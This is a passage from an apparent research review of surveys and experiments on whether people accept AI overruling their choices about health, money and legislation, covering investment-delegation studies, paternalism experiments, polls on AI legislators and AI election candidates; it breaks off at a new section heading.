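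None of the poll questions above described an AI that could overrule a person's choices about their health. Seventy per cent of Americans in Pew's survey were open to AI ordering prescription refills, either alone or with human review, but patients could still choose not to take the medicine.

Of the tasks on Pew's list, deciding insurance claims can most clearly frustrate a patient's wishes, because a refusal may prevent her from getting the treatment she wants. It was also the task that the most respondents (46 per cent) did not want AI to do at all. This is consistent with a particular dislike of AI that can refuse people's requests, but it is weak evidence of that dislike. Insurers usually refuse claims because the policy does not cover them or to limit costs, rather than to protect patients from bad choices. Respondents may also distrust insurers, and the survey did not ask how they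 felt about a human employee refusing the claim.

That missing comparison would matter in any study of override. If 10 per cent of people accepted an AI that forced the man to take his tablets, and 12 per cent accepted a doctor who did the same, most of the objection would be to force. Without the figure for the doctor, the result would look like strong aversion to AI.

Attitudes to public health policy made by humans offer a rough baseline. In cross-national surveys, Sunstein, the behavioural economist Lucia Reisch and colleagues found that many people support health nudges such as calorie labels, but that support drops as measures become more coercive. An AI that enforces treatment would lose support because it is coercive, even among people who don't object to AI itself. Reluctance to be ruled by a machine might reduce support further.

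A law on salt or tobacco applies to everybody, and voters can repeal it. An AI that made the man take his prescribed tablets would single him out, using information about his body and habits, after he had considered the matter and refused. A voter might well support a tax on sugary drinks but be appalled by a refrigerator that would not open for her. A doctor with the same information and the same power to compel the man is a better comparison for his case than a public health law.

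## Acceptance of AI overruling choices about money

Researchers can test attitudes to AI decisions more directly for money than for medicine, because they can pay participants according to their choices. Many Americans tell pollsters they are uncomfortable with AI handling their finances, but participants in paid experiments often entrust investments to an algorithm as readily as to a human. Those participants delegate voluntarily, however. The closest evidence on limits imposed without consent comes from experiments in which one person restricts what another can do with money, and those experiments don't involve AI.

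### Choosing an algorithm to invest

Niszczota and Kaszás (2020), in *Robo-investment aversion*, report five online studies with 3,828 participants. In the first three, people imagined that either a human fund manager or a computer algorithm could decide whether their pension or mutual fund should avoid companies in certain industries. In the third study, the human or algorithm could also choose to invest more heavily in them. Participants rated how permissible this was from 1 to 5, using statements adapted from Bigman and Gray's work on moral decisions. They rated it more permissible for the human each time, with d ranging from −0.25 in the first study to −0.81 in the third. Even so, the human's average ratings were only near the middle of the scale, between 2.95 and 3.48, while the algorithm's were between 2.58 and 2.83.

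In the fourth study, the researchers showed 705 people past share prices and asked whether a group of people with some investment knowledge or a neural network (a program that learns patterns from data) should forecast future prices for them. Participants earned double pay if they picked the more accurate forecaster. Fifty-two per cent picked the algorithm, which is not statistically different from an even split. In the fifth study, the researchers told another 743 people that the humans and the algorithm had performed about equally well, and 57 per cent picked the humans. This is algorithm aversion in the strict sense, but it was clear only among people who owned no shares or no mutual funds.

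Germann and Merkle (2023), in *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, found no aversion to algorithms among young adults who tied their pay to either a human fund manager or an algorithm. In each session, the manager was the student who scored highest on a test of financial knowledge and numeracy. The manager and the algorithm repeatedly chose between a bond that paid €3 and a share that paid either €5 or €1, and the other students could switch between manager and algorithm before each of ten rounds. When fees were equal, 56 per cent started with the algorithm and 63 per cent chose it in the last round. When fees differed, more than 80 per cent chose the cheaper one.

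Unlike the participants in the 2015 forecasting experiments, these students did not lose confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human after bad results. They judged both by their returns, especially recent ones, and paid little attention to whether a decision had been sensible when it was made. This made them slow to notice that the algorithm was slightly better.

In *Delegation Decisions in Finance*, Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues (2019) had 550 working Swedes make 25 investments of 100 kronor (about $11) each, one of which would determine their pay. Participants learned only afterwards that they could have all their decisions replaced. When the replacements came from an algorithm, 37.9 per cent accepted. When they came from a finance professional, 25.9 per cent accepted if the professional would earn the same amount as the participant, and 16.9 per cent if the professional received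 a flat fee. Participants were therefore more willing to accept the algorithm's decisions than a professional's, but most kept their own in every case.

The table shows how much the share choosing an algorithm depends on the alternative and on what people know about it.

| Participants | Alternative to the algorithm | What they knew | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | Knowledgeable amateurs | A bonus for picking the more accurate | 52% |
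| Online workers | Knowledgeable amateurs | Both had performed about equally well | 43% |
| Students, first round | Highest-scoring student | The fees were equal | 56% |
| Students, last round | Highest-scoring student | How both had invested so far | 63% |
| Working Swedes | Their own investments | It maximised expected profit at a risk level they set | 38% |

People's aversion to algorithms also depends on the kind of question they are asked. Whether an algorithm should have the authority to exclude companies from a pension fund is partly about legitimacy, while picking a forecaster for a bonus is mostly about accuracy. Niszczota and Kaszás found strong aversion on the first kind of question and little or none on the second, among similar participants. An AI that overrules people would raise both kinds.

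Participants in some experiments may also have shown no aversion because they had little to lose. The Swedes kept their 100 kronor whatever happened, and the students' investments always paid something. Bizer and Filiz (2024), in *Casting out the devil with beelzebub*, found that people were less willing to use an algorithm that demonstrably outperformed a human expert when they risked a loss. People with their life savings at stake could easily be warier.

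Swedish participants who invested in real life reported delegating more to finance professionals than to algorithms, the opposite of the preference found in the experiment. Holzmeister and colleagues suggest that this is because banks had offered few of them an algorithm, people may trust an algorithm built by researchers more than one built by a bank, and no real product can promise to maximise profit. Low participation could also matter, since only about one in fifteen of the people invited from the general population completed the experiment.

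### Limits that customers cannot lift

In the Swedish experiment, the algorithm's portfolio replaced decisions that participants had already made, which partly resembles overruling them. But participants had to agree to the replacement, and they told the algorithm how much risk to take on a scale from 1 to 4, so it could correct their choice of investments but not their goals. Nobody asked the 62 per cent who refused whether they would have tolerated the replacement if it had been imposed on them.

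Automatic limits on money differ mainly in what the customer can still do about them:

| Arrangement | What the customer can do | Kind of authority |
|---|---|---|
| An AI moves spare income into savings | Switch it off or move the money back | Delegation |
| An AI enforces a monthly gambling limit that she set earlier | Wait until next month | A commitment made in advance |
| An AI holds a large transfer for a day | Wait, then confirm it | Override of the timing only |
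| An AI refuses a transfer to a suspected swindler, whatever she says | Nothing | Override, correcting a factual mistake |
| An AI blocks all her betting because it considers betting bad for her | Nothing | Override, correcting her priorities |

People would probably accept an AI blocking a payment to a swindler far more readily than one blocking a bet, because a customer who sends money to a fake landlord wants a flat and the payment won't get her one. The bank's motives may be mixed, though, since blocking the payment saves it money if it has to refund fraud victims.

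The investment experiments don't show how many people would accept a blocked payment, compulsory saving or a spending limit, because none of them tested these. They also don't record how often bank customers reverse automatic settings. Records of the one-day holds would be more informative than records of automatic savings transfers, because customers have to act to complete a held payment but can forget about an automatic transfer. If 80 out of 100 customers confirmed their held payments the next day, a permanent block would have overruled at least those 80.

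The experiments are also a poor guide to AI agents that shop, pay bills or negotiate for people. Their algorithms forecast prices or divided money between a few assets, and everyone wanted a higher return. An agent that decides whether its user can afford a holiday has to weigh the holiday against other things she wants, and its answer cannot be checked against a market price.

Supporters of compulsion can point out that the people who most need help may not ask for it. In the Swedish experiment, people who made worse investment decisions were somewhat more likely to delegate to the algorithm, which suggests that a voluntary service would reach them. But Holzmeister and colleagues also cite research by Bhattacharya and colleagues in which brokerage clients were offered unbiased advice, and those who most needed it were the least likely to obtain it. If that is the usual pattern, voluntary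 delegation would leave out many of the people an AI could help most. That would be a reason to favour override, though it doesn't show that these people would accept it.

### When one person limits another's options

Economists have studied paternalism about money by giving some participants power over others. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) call the person with the power a Choice Architect and the other person a Chooser. The Chooser receives one payment on the day of the experiment and another half a year later, and can increase the first only by accepting less in total, which is a small-scale version of the choice pension savers face.

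The experiment works as follows:

1. The Choice Architect sees three options and decides which of them the Chooser may have. She must leave at least one.
2. She can write the Chooser a message, or mark any option with an asterisk that warns him against it.
3. The Chooser ranks all three options without knowing which are available.
4. He receives the available option that he ranked highest.

The second step separates paternalism from advice. If a Choice Architect only thought she knew something the Chooser didn't, she could tell him. If she removes an option anyway, she doesn't trust him to choose well even after hearing her advice. She also can't claim to be saving him effort or temptation, because the third step makes him consider every option regardless.

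When one option paid nothing on the day and €15 later, 15 per cent of Choice Architects withheld the option of €2 on the day and €9 later. Thirty-one per cent withheld the option of €4 on the day and €2 later, which would have paid the Chooser €9 less in total. More than two thirds therefore left the Chooser free to make a choice that most people would consider foolish.

Those who intervened mostly believed they were helping. They imposed slightly more patience when all payments lay in the future, so they were not just protecting people from the temptation of immediate cash. They also took some account of what Choosers wanted, setting stricter limits for those who described themselves as impatient and unhappy about it than for those who were content to be impatient.

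Ambuehl and colleagues compared two explanations of how people decide what is good for someone else. A Choice Architect who regrets her own impatience might try to save others from the same mistake, in which case impatient people would impose the most patience. Or she might treat her own preferences as right for everybody, in which case patient people would impose the most. The results strongly supported the second explanation. They are also slight evidence against the idea that impatient people secretly want someone to restrain them, because impatient people did not seem eager to restrain others.

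### Information, caps and waiting periods

People intervene much less in another person's choice when that person is fully informed. In Grossmann's *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), Choosers picked between a lottery and a safe amount of money, and Choice Architects could respect the choice or impose one of the two options. Some Choosers knew the odds of the lottery, while others had only seen it played a limited number of times. Knowing the odds reduced the rate of intervention by more than 60 per cent. Most Choice Architects gave Choosers information when they could, and the minority who withheld it were more likely to intervene.

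If people apply the same standard to AI, they would want it to explain the risks before blocking a choice, and many would then want it to let the customer decide. There would be little support for an AI that overrules informed adults. But an AI might know things that it cannot usefully explain to a customer, and the experiment did not cover that kind of customer ignorance.

Even Choice Architects who knew what the Chooser preferred gave their own preference about as much weight as the Chooser's. They also favoured the safe option. When both people preferred the safe amount, Choice Architects imposed it in 79.6 per cent of cases, but when both preferred the lottery, they imposed it in only 52.2 per cent. An AI built to intervene as people do for one another might therefore be more cautious than its designers or its users.

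A larger study, Grossmann's *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2026), used a representative panel of American adults, of whom 2,702 made rules for a stranger. The stranger faced 25 boxes, each worth $20, and could open as many as he liked. One box, chosen at random, wiped out all his winnings if he opened it. For n boxes, his average winnings would be:

expected winnings = $20 × n × (25 − n) / 25

The expected winnings are $124.80 for 12 or 13 boxes and fall to $80 for 20. Participants could cap the number of boxes a stranger opened, and 67.9 per cent of those who had no other tool did so. On average, across the whole study, participants thought the stranger should open 9.6 boxes but allowed him 17.5. Beyond 13 boxes, each extra box increases the risk and lowers the expected winnings. A typical cap therefore ruled out only choices that were worse on both counts, though a stranger who enjoyed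 gambling would still have lost something he wanted.

Some participants could also make the stranger wait a day before deciding. Having this option did not lead them to relax their caps, which suggests that people did not use force only because they had nothing gentler. In this group, 64.5 per cent set a cap, 38.7 per cent imposed the delay, and 78.0 per cent did at least one. Similarly, in the banking example, offering a one-day hold on large transfers might not reduce public demand for outright limits.

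The gap between two thirds and the 15 and 31 per cent in the experiment with delayed payments doesn't show that Americans are keener on paternalism. A cap can be loose, whereas withholding an option removes it entirely. Participants also had to enter 25 to leave the stranger's choice unrestricted, so some may have entered a lower number because they thought they were supposed to. And each participant's rule had almost no chance of affecting anybody, because the experiment had only four Choosers, each of whom received the rule of one randomly selected participant.

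### Restricting others and being restricted

Two thirds of the American participants capped a stranger's risk, while most of the Swedish participants would not let an algorithm replace their own investments. Other experiments show that people will pay to make a decision themselves. People may accept restrictions on others that they would refuse for themselves, but these results do not establish that, because the two groups played different games and the Swedes were turning down a service rather than a limit.

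A less hypocritical explanation is that people may support restrictions on everyone, including themselves, when those restrictions would barely affect them. Ambuehl and colleagues asked their participants about taxing harmful products and regulating expensive short-term loans in a neighbouring country. People who restricted others in the laboratory were much more likely to support these policies, and light drinkers were more supportive of a higher alcohol tax than heavier drinkers. A light drinker might happily accept the same tax at home, since she would hardly pay it. Likewise, a man who never gambles may support an AI that blocks everyone's bets, including his own, but be furious if it stops him from buying a motorcycle.

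People also misjudge how often their rules will stop others from doing what they want. Choice Architects wrongly assumed that Choosers would tend to make the same choices as the Architects themselves. Patient Choice Architects set stricter limits than impatient ones, but both groups expected their limits to block Choosers about equally often. Some support for automatic spending limits could therefore come from people who think the limits would affect hardly anyone.

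A fair test would use only limits that prevent people from doing what they chose. Participants could first decide how many boxes to open. The researchers would then ask half of them whether a cap three boxes below their own choice should stand, and ask the other half the same about a cap three boxes below a stranger's choice. Within each half, some would read that a person had set the cap for the player's own good, and others that an AI had.

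Suppose 50 per cent of people accept a cap set by a person on a stranger and 30 per cent accept one on themselves, while the figures for a cap set by an AI are 45 and 10 per cent. Acceptance would be 20 points lower for a cap on oneself than for one on a stranger if a person set it, and 35 points lower if an AI did. The extra 15 points would measure a reluctance to be overruled by a machine, which questions about other people would miss. A poll that asked whether AI should be able to stop "problem gamblers" from betting would come close to measuring acceptance of an AI's cap on strangers, at 45 per cent, but the 10 per cent who accept one on themselves is the relevant figure for someone facing the limit.

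## Support for replacing legislators with AI

Pollsters have found anything from almost no support for AI legislators to majority support, and most of the gap seems to come from differences in their questions. An AI that took a legislator's seat would share the power to impose taxes, bans and waiting periods on people who do not want them, and voters might lose the chance to remove it at an election.

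### What the European polls asked

The most quoted figure comes from *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021), by Spain's IE University, which surveyed 2,769 adults in nine European countries, China and the United States in January 2021. Researchers asked how people would feel about "reducing the number of national parliamentarians in your country" and giving the freed seats to an AI algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". Fifty-one per cent of Europeans were in favour, though only 16 per cent strongly. Within Europe, support ranged from 66 per cent in Spain to 31 per cent in the United Kingdom, where 69 per cent were against. Support was 40 per cent in the United States and 75 per cent in China.

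In its press release, IE University announced that half of Europeans wanted to "replace national MPs with robots". The question described something milder, and it bundled several proposals together:

- There would be fewer human politicians, which some people want whether or not an AI is involved.
- The AI would get only some of the seats, so the remaining members could outvote it.
- The AI would work for the respondent's interests. No parliament can maximise everybody's interests at once, since a landlord and her tenant want different rent laws, but each of them could answer while picturing an AI on their own side.
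- The AI would have access to the respondent's data, which could put off people who otherwise liked the idea.

The first three probably raised support and the last probably lowered it. A yes could therefore mean several things, and so could a no.

Respondents also had to take a side, because the four possible answers did not include "I don't know". Many people chose that answer when the same survey offered it, including 20 per cent of Europeans on a question about taxing technology companies, a subject that had been in the news for years. Presumably at least as many had no settled view on AI legislators, but the survey counted them as supporters or opponents.

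The 51 per cent figure also does not establish that most Europeans were in favour. It is the simple average of the nine national figures, so Estonia counts as much as Germany. Weighting by population would bring it to about 50 per cent. Each country had about 250 respondents, which would give each national figure a margin of error of about 6 points even in a random sample. These respondents came from commercial panels, which they had joined through social media, mailings or referrals.

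More than 60 per cent of Europeans aged 25 to 34 were in favour of replacing legislators with AI, while most of those over 55 were against. Some of this difference may be real, but part of it may come from careless answers, which are more common among young people in opt-in samples.

The Chinese figure should be read differently because Chinese citizens do not choose their national legislators in competitive elections. They would therefore give up less by replacing some legislators with an algorithm.

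IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* reported 25 per cent support in 2019, about half the 2021 figure, but the two surveys differed in their questions and countries. The 2019 question was whether an AI or politicians should make important national decisions, and it did not mention cutting the number of politicians. Ireland was surveyed only in 2019, and Estonia, Poland and Sweden only in 2021.

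The national results are another reason to doubt that opinion changed so fast. In 2019, IE University singled out the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom for above-average support, at about one in three. In 2021, these three had the lowest support of the nine countries. It is more plausible that the two questions measured different things, or that small national samples produced erratic results, than that attitudes reversed in two years.

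The 2019 survey covered 2,500 adults, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?*. A quarter of respondents preferred AI to politicians, and 70 per cent wanted politicians to take strong measures against automation. IE University's researchers saw a paradox in the results, because people were disillusioned with governments but wanted governments to protect them from technology. However, most of the people who wanted these measures could have been among the three quarters who did not prefer AI.

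### A Russian poll with similar wording

A narrow majority also supported the idea in a Russian poll conducted between 20 April and 8 May 2026, according to CNews' *Каждый второй россиянин готов заменить госслужащих на ИИ* ("Every second Russian is ready to replace civil servants with AI"). SuperJob, a recruitment website, asked 1,600 economically active adults about giving some seats in the Duma, the lower house of parliament, to an AI that would analyse data about voters to defend citizens' interests. Fifty-four per cent were in favour and 46 per cent against. Supporters held their view more firmly, with 25 per cent definitely in favour and 15 per cent definitely against.

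This proposal resembles IE University's in its most attractive features. The AI would get only some of the seats, and the question described the AI as being on the citizens' side. The similar results, 54 and 51 per cent, are therefore not independent evidence that people would accept an AI legislator whose loyalties were in doubt.

SuperJob's result does not represent all Russians, because the sample left out pensioners and others who are not economically active. If SuperJob recruited respondents from its own users, the sample would also lean towards people who look for work online. Support was much higher among men (62 per cent) than among women (46 per cent), so a sample with too many of either would distort the total.

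In Russia, older respondents were more supportive than younger ones, the opposite of the European pattern. The Russian sample excluded pensioners, which may explain some of the difference, since its older respondents were still economically active and many of the older Europeans would have retired. But the Russian result suggests that enthusiasm for AI legislators isn't simply a matter of being young.

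In comments that SuperJob collected, one supporter thought an AI would "at least be honest", and another thought it could consider the opinions of millions without populism. Opponents said that an AI follows its creators' instructions and cannot answer for its mistakes. On a separate question about civil servants, one commenter predicted that the AI would be badly trained and that other officials with access to its settings would take over. Neither the Russian nor the European question specified who would control the AI.

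### Six levels of authority

In Germany, 46 per cent favoured IE University's proposal. König (2023), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, found far less support there when he separated the kinds of authority an AI could have. He surveyed 1,115 members of an online panel, chosen to represent Germans aged 18 to 74. They rated six uses of AI on a five-point scale:

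1. performing routine administrative tasks
2. performing complex administrative tasks
3. helping to prepare political decisions, for example in ministries
4. assisting members of parliament with their decisions
5. taking decisions that politicians would otherwise take
6. competing in elections

Routine administration was the only use of AI with average acceptance above 3, the middle of the scale. Acceptance was lower where the AI had more authority, and very low for AI making politicians' decisions or competing in elections. Only about 10 per cent of respondents scored 3 or higher on replacing politicians, and some of those were neutral.

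König suspects that many people who agreed with IE University's question just wanted a smaller parliament, perhaps because they were unhappy with politics. His own question included neither a smaller parliament nor a promise that the AI would maximise anyone's interests, and respondents without an opinion could choose the middle of the scale instead of being pushed into a yes or a no. He also removed people who rushed through the survey or failed an attention check, which should have eliminated some careless approval.

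König's respondents were rejecting future AI as well as the AI of the time. The survey told them about real cases in which AI could assist or replace professionals, and asked them to bear in mind that the technology would probably become more advanced. They may still have imagined only a modest improvement; König published his results online in November 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. But the low scores suggest that telling people AI will improve is not enough to end their opposition.

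The low score for AI candidates is somewhat surprising because an AI could take office only if voters elected it, and they could presumably vote it out again. People who object to AI legislators only because nobody consented to them should not mind an AI on the ballot. Perhaps respondents thought that other voters would be fooled, or that humans should govern even when the public chooses otherwise.

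American and British results are closer to König's than to IE University's. In the 2025 Pew survey that Kennedy and colleagues reported, 60 per cent of Americans saw no role for AI in governing the country. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports that people surveyed in the United Kingdom and Japan were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly resisted handing democratic decisions to machines.

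### Legitimacy and results

Political scientists distinguish between output legitimacy, which a government earns through its results, input legitimacy, which it has when its decisions reflect what citizens want, and throughput legitimacy, which it has when it reaches those decisions through a proper process. A defender of AI legislators could argue that people would come to accept them once an AI produced better policies. That argument relies on output legitimacy, and an AI that did very well on results could still have little input or throughput legitimacy.

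In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, Starke and Lünich (2020) report a German experiment that compared decisions by European Union politicians alone, an AI alone, and politicians and an AI together. Respondents thought that politicians alone gave citizens the most influence. They rated the process and results of joint decisions about as highly as those of decisions by politicians alone. They tended to regard an AI that decided alone as illegitimate. König takes the study as evidence that people may find AI unacceptable in politics even if it delivers better results.

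This may partly explain why the polls differ. IE University and SuperJob described parliaments where an AI would sit alongside human members, which resembles the joint arrangement that Starke and Lünich's respondents tolerated. König's fifth level, where the AI makes the decision itself, is closer to an AI deciding alone. Someone could consistently support giving an AI 50 of 400 seats but oppose giving it all of them.

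König argues that good results might not be enough. Following the legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt, he says that an AI system optimises goals someone has already defined, whereas much of democratic politics is arguing about what the goals should be. For example, an AI might find the cheapest way to halve traffic deaths, but a parliament first has to decide how many deaths to prevent, given that doing so slows journeys. People also have less reason to contest a policy if they believe an AI has found the optimal one, and contesting decisions is part of how a democracy corrects itself.

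The argument that AI legislators would lack legitimacy because they cannot deliberate is weaker against a system that can discuss goals and revise them after hearing objections, as current language models can at least appear to do. Such a system could still lack legitimacy for another reason, such as not having been elected.

### Whether AI would decide better than representatives

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that collects public views on AI, runs online sessions called Global Dialogues, each with about 1,000 people from dozens of countries. It has repeatedly asked participants whether they agree that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. In the fourth round, in 2025, 38 per cent agreed, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*. Agnew, the project's research director,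 gives 37 per cent, as does *How the World Lives with AI*, the project's summary of the year's results. The project reported that 36.6 per cent agreed in the ninth round, in 2026.

The Collective Intelligence Project's post *Democracy and AI* (2025) almost certainly mislabels a figure when it puts agreement that AI could make better decisions than "local elected representatives" at 58 per cent. In the fourth round, 58 per cent was the share of people who trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and all the other accounts put the share who believed AI could make better decisions at 37 or 38 per cent. The word "local" leaves a small possibility that the post refers to a separate question, but about 37 per cent is the figure to use.

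The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that agreement rose slightly in each of three rounds between March and August 2025. The rise did not continue in 2026. With about 1,000 people in each round, differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance, so opinion may not have changed.

These percentages do not describe the world's population. Participants in the ninth round came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 67 per cent of them were under 35. People who earn money online and use AI regularly could well favour AI more than other people do. Agreement bias may also have inflated the figure, because respondents judged a single statement.

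The comparison of trust is easy to misread too. In the fourth round, 58 per cent trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28 per cent trusted elected officials to do so. The Collective Intelligence Project sometimes summarises this as 58 per cent of people trusting chatbots more than their representatives, but some of the 58 per cent also trusted their representatives. The share who trusted the chatbot and did not trust elected officials must lie between these limits:

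lowest possible share = 58% − 28% = 30%

highest possible share = 58%

Even the lower limit is a lot of people, but a chatbot and a representative have different jobs. A chatbot that helps a user write a complaint about a planned housing estate serves her interests without hearing from people on the housing waiting list. Her representative also has to consider those people, and may have to disappoint her. An AI legislator would face the same conflicts, so it could quickly lose the trust people place in chatbots.

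Agnew reports that more people trusted chatbots (56.6 per cent) than trusted AI companies (34.6 per cent). This gap matters more for a legislature than for private use, because a company or a ministry would have to build and maintain the AI legislator. Voters can ignore a chatbot's advice, but they would have to obey a law that a company's software had helped to pass.

### An AI that overrides rules or authorities

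*Democracy and AI* also contains one of the few published figures on AI override. Twenty-eight per cent thought that an AI should overrule existing rules or authorities whenever its calculations point to a better result. (The match with the 28 per cent who trusted elected officials is a coincidence.)

Letting an AI set aside established rules based on its own calculation goes further than replacing legislators with AI, because an AI with a seat in parliament would still act within the rules. A law passed by an elected parliament is an established rule, so respondents who agreed that an AI could do this were apparently willing to let it overrule a democratic decision. However, they may have been thinking of smaller cases, such as an AI that lets an ambulance through a red light.

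But the statement is about an AI that overrules authorities, not one that overrules the respondent. A man whose council has refused him a building permit might want an AI to overrule the council without wanting it to overrule him. In the pension example, an AI that broke a scheme's rules to give the saver the 4 per cent rate she wanted would fit the statement, although this would be the opposite of paternalism. The statement also doesn't specify who the outcome would be better for. The 28 per cent figure should therefore not be used as an estimate of support for benevolent AI paternalism, or as an upper or lower limit on it.

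Agreement that AI could make better decisions was about nine points higher than agreement that it should override rules or authorities. The gap is only a rough guide because the figures may come from different rounds. Still, it makes sense that some people would think an AI wiser than their government and not want it to break the law. In the 2026 round, about two thirds said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it was more accurate than humans.

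### Distrust of politicians

The researchers behind the European polls link their results to disillusionment. Diego Rubio, who directed the centre at IE University that ran the 2019 survey, said that the preference for AI "probably relates to" growing mistrust of governments and politicians. According to Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows*, his colleague Oscar Jonsson pointed in 2021 to a decades-long decline of belief in democracy and to people's tendency to blame politicians. He added that few people know who their MP is or what their MP is doing.

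These interpretations are reasonable, but they are not findings about individuals. Testing them requires checking whether people who distrust politicians are more likely to want AI to replace them. König did this with three measures: satisfaction with how democracy works, alienation from politicians, and trust in institutions such as parliament and the courts. When he analyzed all three together, along with respondents' other views and characteristics, only satisfaction with democracy made a clear difference. Dissatisfied people were slightly more willing to let AI replace politicians. Trust in institutions had a similar effect when he analyzed it without the other two measures.

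König concludes that support for AI in politics is not mainly an expression of discontent, and that people are very unlikely to call for AI to fix politics if it deteriorates. They might prefer other remedies, such as more chances to take part in decisions themselves. His evidence is somewhat limited because few of his respondents favoured replacement, which left little support to explain. Discontent could matter more for a proposal like IE University's, which would remove some politicians and so might appeal to angry voters.

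### Belief in rule by experts

People may also like the idea of AI legislators because they prefer experts to politicians. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), the American political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued that many people dislike political conflict and would happily leave decisions to someone competent who had nothing to gain from them. An AI seems to suit these people well, since it has no career to advance or donors to please.

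Sympathy for expert rule is widespread. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey of 24 countries, a median of 58 per cent thought it would be good for experts, not elected officials, to make decisions. König cites research from 2008 in which majorities in 19 of 27 European Union countries viewed expert rule favourably. If these people felt the same way about machines, AI legislators would have many potential supporters.

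In König's survey, people who wanted experts to govern were no more likely than others to want AI to replace politicians. He suggests that they have human experts in mind. Some alternative versions of his measure did show a weak link between the two views.

Differences between countries do not fit the theory either. According to studies that König cites, more than a third of people in both Spain and the United Kingdom hold the attitudes that Hibbing and Theiss-Morse described. Yet support for giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm was 66 per cent in Spain and 31 per cent in the United Kingdom.

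Support for experts may also be limited in similar ways to support for AI. König cites a 2021 study by the political scientist Eri Bertsou, who found that citizens favour experts for designing and implementing policies but not for making the final decision. König's own respondents likewise accepted AI more readily in administration than in high politics. People who express support for expert rule in general might therefore still want elected politicians to make the final decision on laws.

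### Ideas of democracy

König found clearer links with what people think democracy is for. He asked about several ideas of it, which a person could combine:

| Idea of democracy | What its supporters want | Support for AI replacing politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Competing views and continual challenge to decisions | Lower |
| Populist | Politics that carries out the single true will of the people | Lower |
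| Expert-led | Experts who find the best policies | No clear difference |
| Majoritarian-relativist | Politics that gives people whatever they currently want | Higher |
| Post-democratic | Professional politicians who get on with governing undisturbed | Higher |

Populists are known for wanting to throw politicians out, but König deliberately left hostility to elites out of his measure of populism, so it captures only the belief that government should express the people's will. Someone with that belief has little reason to hand power to a machine that works out the best policy from data, which helps explain the result for populism.

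The people most open to AI legislators seem to care mainly about what government delivers, such as good roads and low taxes, and little about who makes the decisions. They are also the most likely to be content with an AI that governs well without consulting anyone, although König did not ask them about an AI that overrules individuals.

These ideas of democracy made hardly any difference to support for AI in administration or as an assistant to politicians. General optimism about AI was by far the best predictor of support for both uses. Together with the other characteristics König measured, it accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in support for AI in administration and 35 per cent for AI as an assistant, but only 16 per cent for AI replacing politicians. Optimism mattered less than half as much for support for replacing politicians. Coming to like AI at work or at home may therefore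 make people more willing to see it in government offices, but is less likely to make them want it to replace politicians.

### Support for AI or opposition to politicians

In IE University's 2021 survey, the same respondents also chose between a human and an AI for a decision on their social welfare payments, which helps test why people wanted AI in parliament. If they wanted it because they think AI decides better than humans, they should also want it to decide on welfare. Respondents were told that AI is often more accurate than humans, which gave them another reason to choose it.

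| Country | In favour of giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm | Would rather have an AI decide on their welfare payments |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 66% | 41% |
| Italy | 59% | 37% |
| Estonia | 56% | 37% |
| Poland | 55% | 31% |
| France | 52% | 24% |
| Sweden | 47% | 32% |
| Germany | 46% | 24% |
| Netherlands | 44% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 31% | 22% |

In every country, more people favoured AI in parliament than on welfare decisions, by 21 percentage points on average. So at least some supporters of AI legislators did not prefer AI to humans for every kind of decision. They may dislike politicians, or the difference may come from the questions, since the welfare question made people choose between a human and an AI, while they could support a parliament that had both.

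But support for AI in parliament was highest where support for AI in welfare was also highest. Across the nine countries, the correlation between the two is about 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Attitudes to parliament alone would not produce that pattern unless countries that are fed up with their politicians are equally fed up with their civil servants. The differences between countries probably reflect views of both AI and government, but national samples of about 250 people are too small to separate the two.

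In Russia, SuperJob found that 55 per cent of respondents supported AI doing the work of civil servants and 54 per cent supported giving it some of the Duma's seats. It therefore found no sign of particular hostility to legislators. Respondents may have distrusted officials and deputies equally, or they may have favoured AI for its own sake.

Pollsters could separate support for AI legislators from support for having fewer politicians by asking randomly assigned groups about different plans for the same 100 parliamentary seats. One group would be asked about abolishing the seats, another about filling them with independent experts, and a third about filling them with an AI. If 45 per cent favoured abolition and 51 per cent favoured the AI, adding the AI would have raised support by only six points. If 70 per cent favoured abolition and 51 per cent favoured the AI, adding the AI would have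 lowered support, even though journalists could still report that half the public wanted AI in parliament.

### Votes for AI candidates

A few people have had the chance to vote for an AI. In 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, on a promise to let AI shape the city's policies. He received about 4,000 votes, a little under a tenth of the total, and finished last of three candidates.

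In the 2024 British general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in the Brighton Pavilion constituency as "AI Steve", a digital version of himself that answered voters' questions and collected their opinions on policy. He received 179 votes and came last.

Support for AI in real elections has been much lower than IE University's 51 per cent or even the Collective Intelligence Project's 37 per cent. Elections are a harsh test, though, because candidates without a major party behind them usually do badly in Britain, and a voter who liked the idea of AI in parliament might still have cared more about which party would govern. Matsuda faced only two opponents, so some of his votes may have been protests against them. Neither result shows how the candidate would have done without the AI.

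Both candidates also proposed a smaller role for AI than the polls described, since a human would have held the office and could have ignored the AI's recommendations. Endacott planned to sit in Parliament himself and vote as his constituents wished, using the AI to gather their views. His supporters were therefore voting for a representative who promised to follow their wishes more closely than usual, which is almost the opposite of an AI that overrules people for their own good.

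## Support for AI in place of officials and judges

Most people deal with the state through officials such as tax inspectors, benefit caseworkers and judges, rather than through legislators. These officials apply rules that others made, so an AI in their place would seem to take less power than one in parliament. König's German respondents did accept AI more readily in routine administration than in high politics. An AI in these posts could still overrule people, by refusing a citizen's request or sending her to prison. It would usually do so for the sake of others rather than for the person's own good.

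### Dividing influence between AI and people

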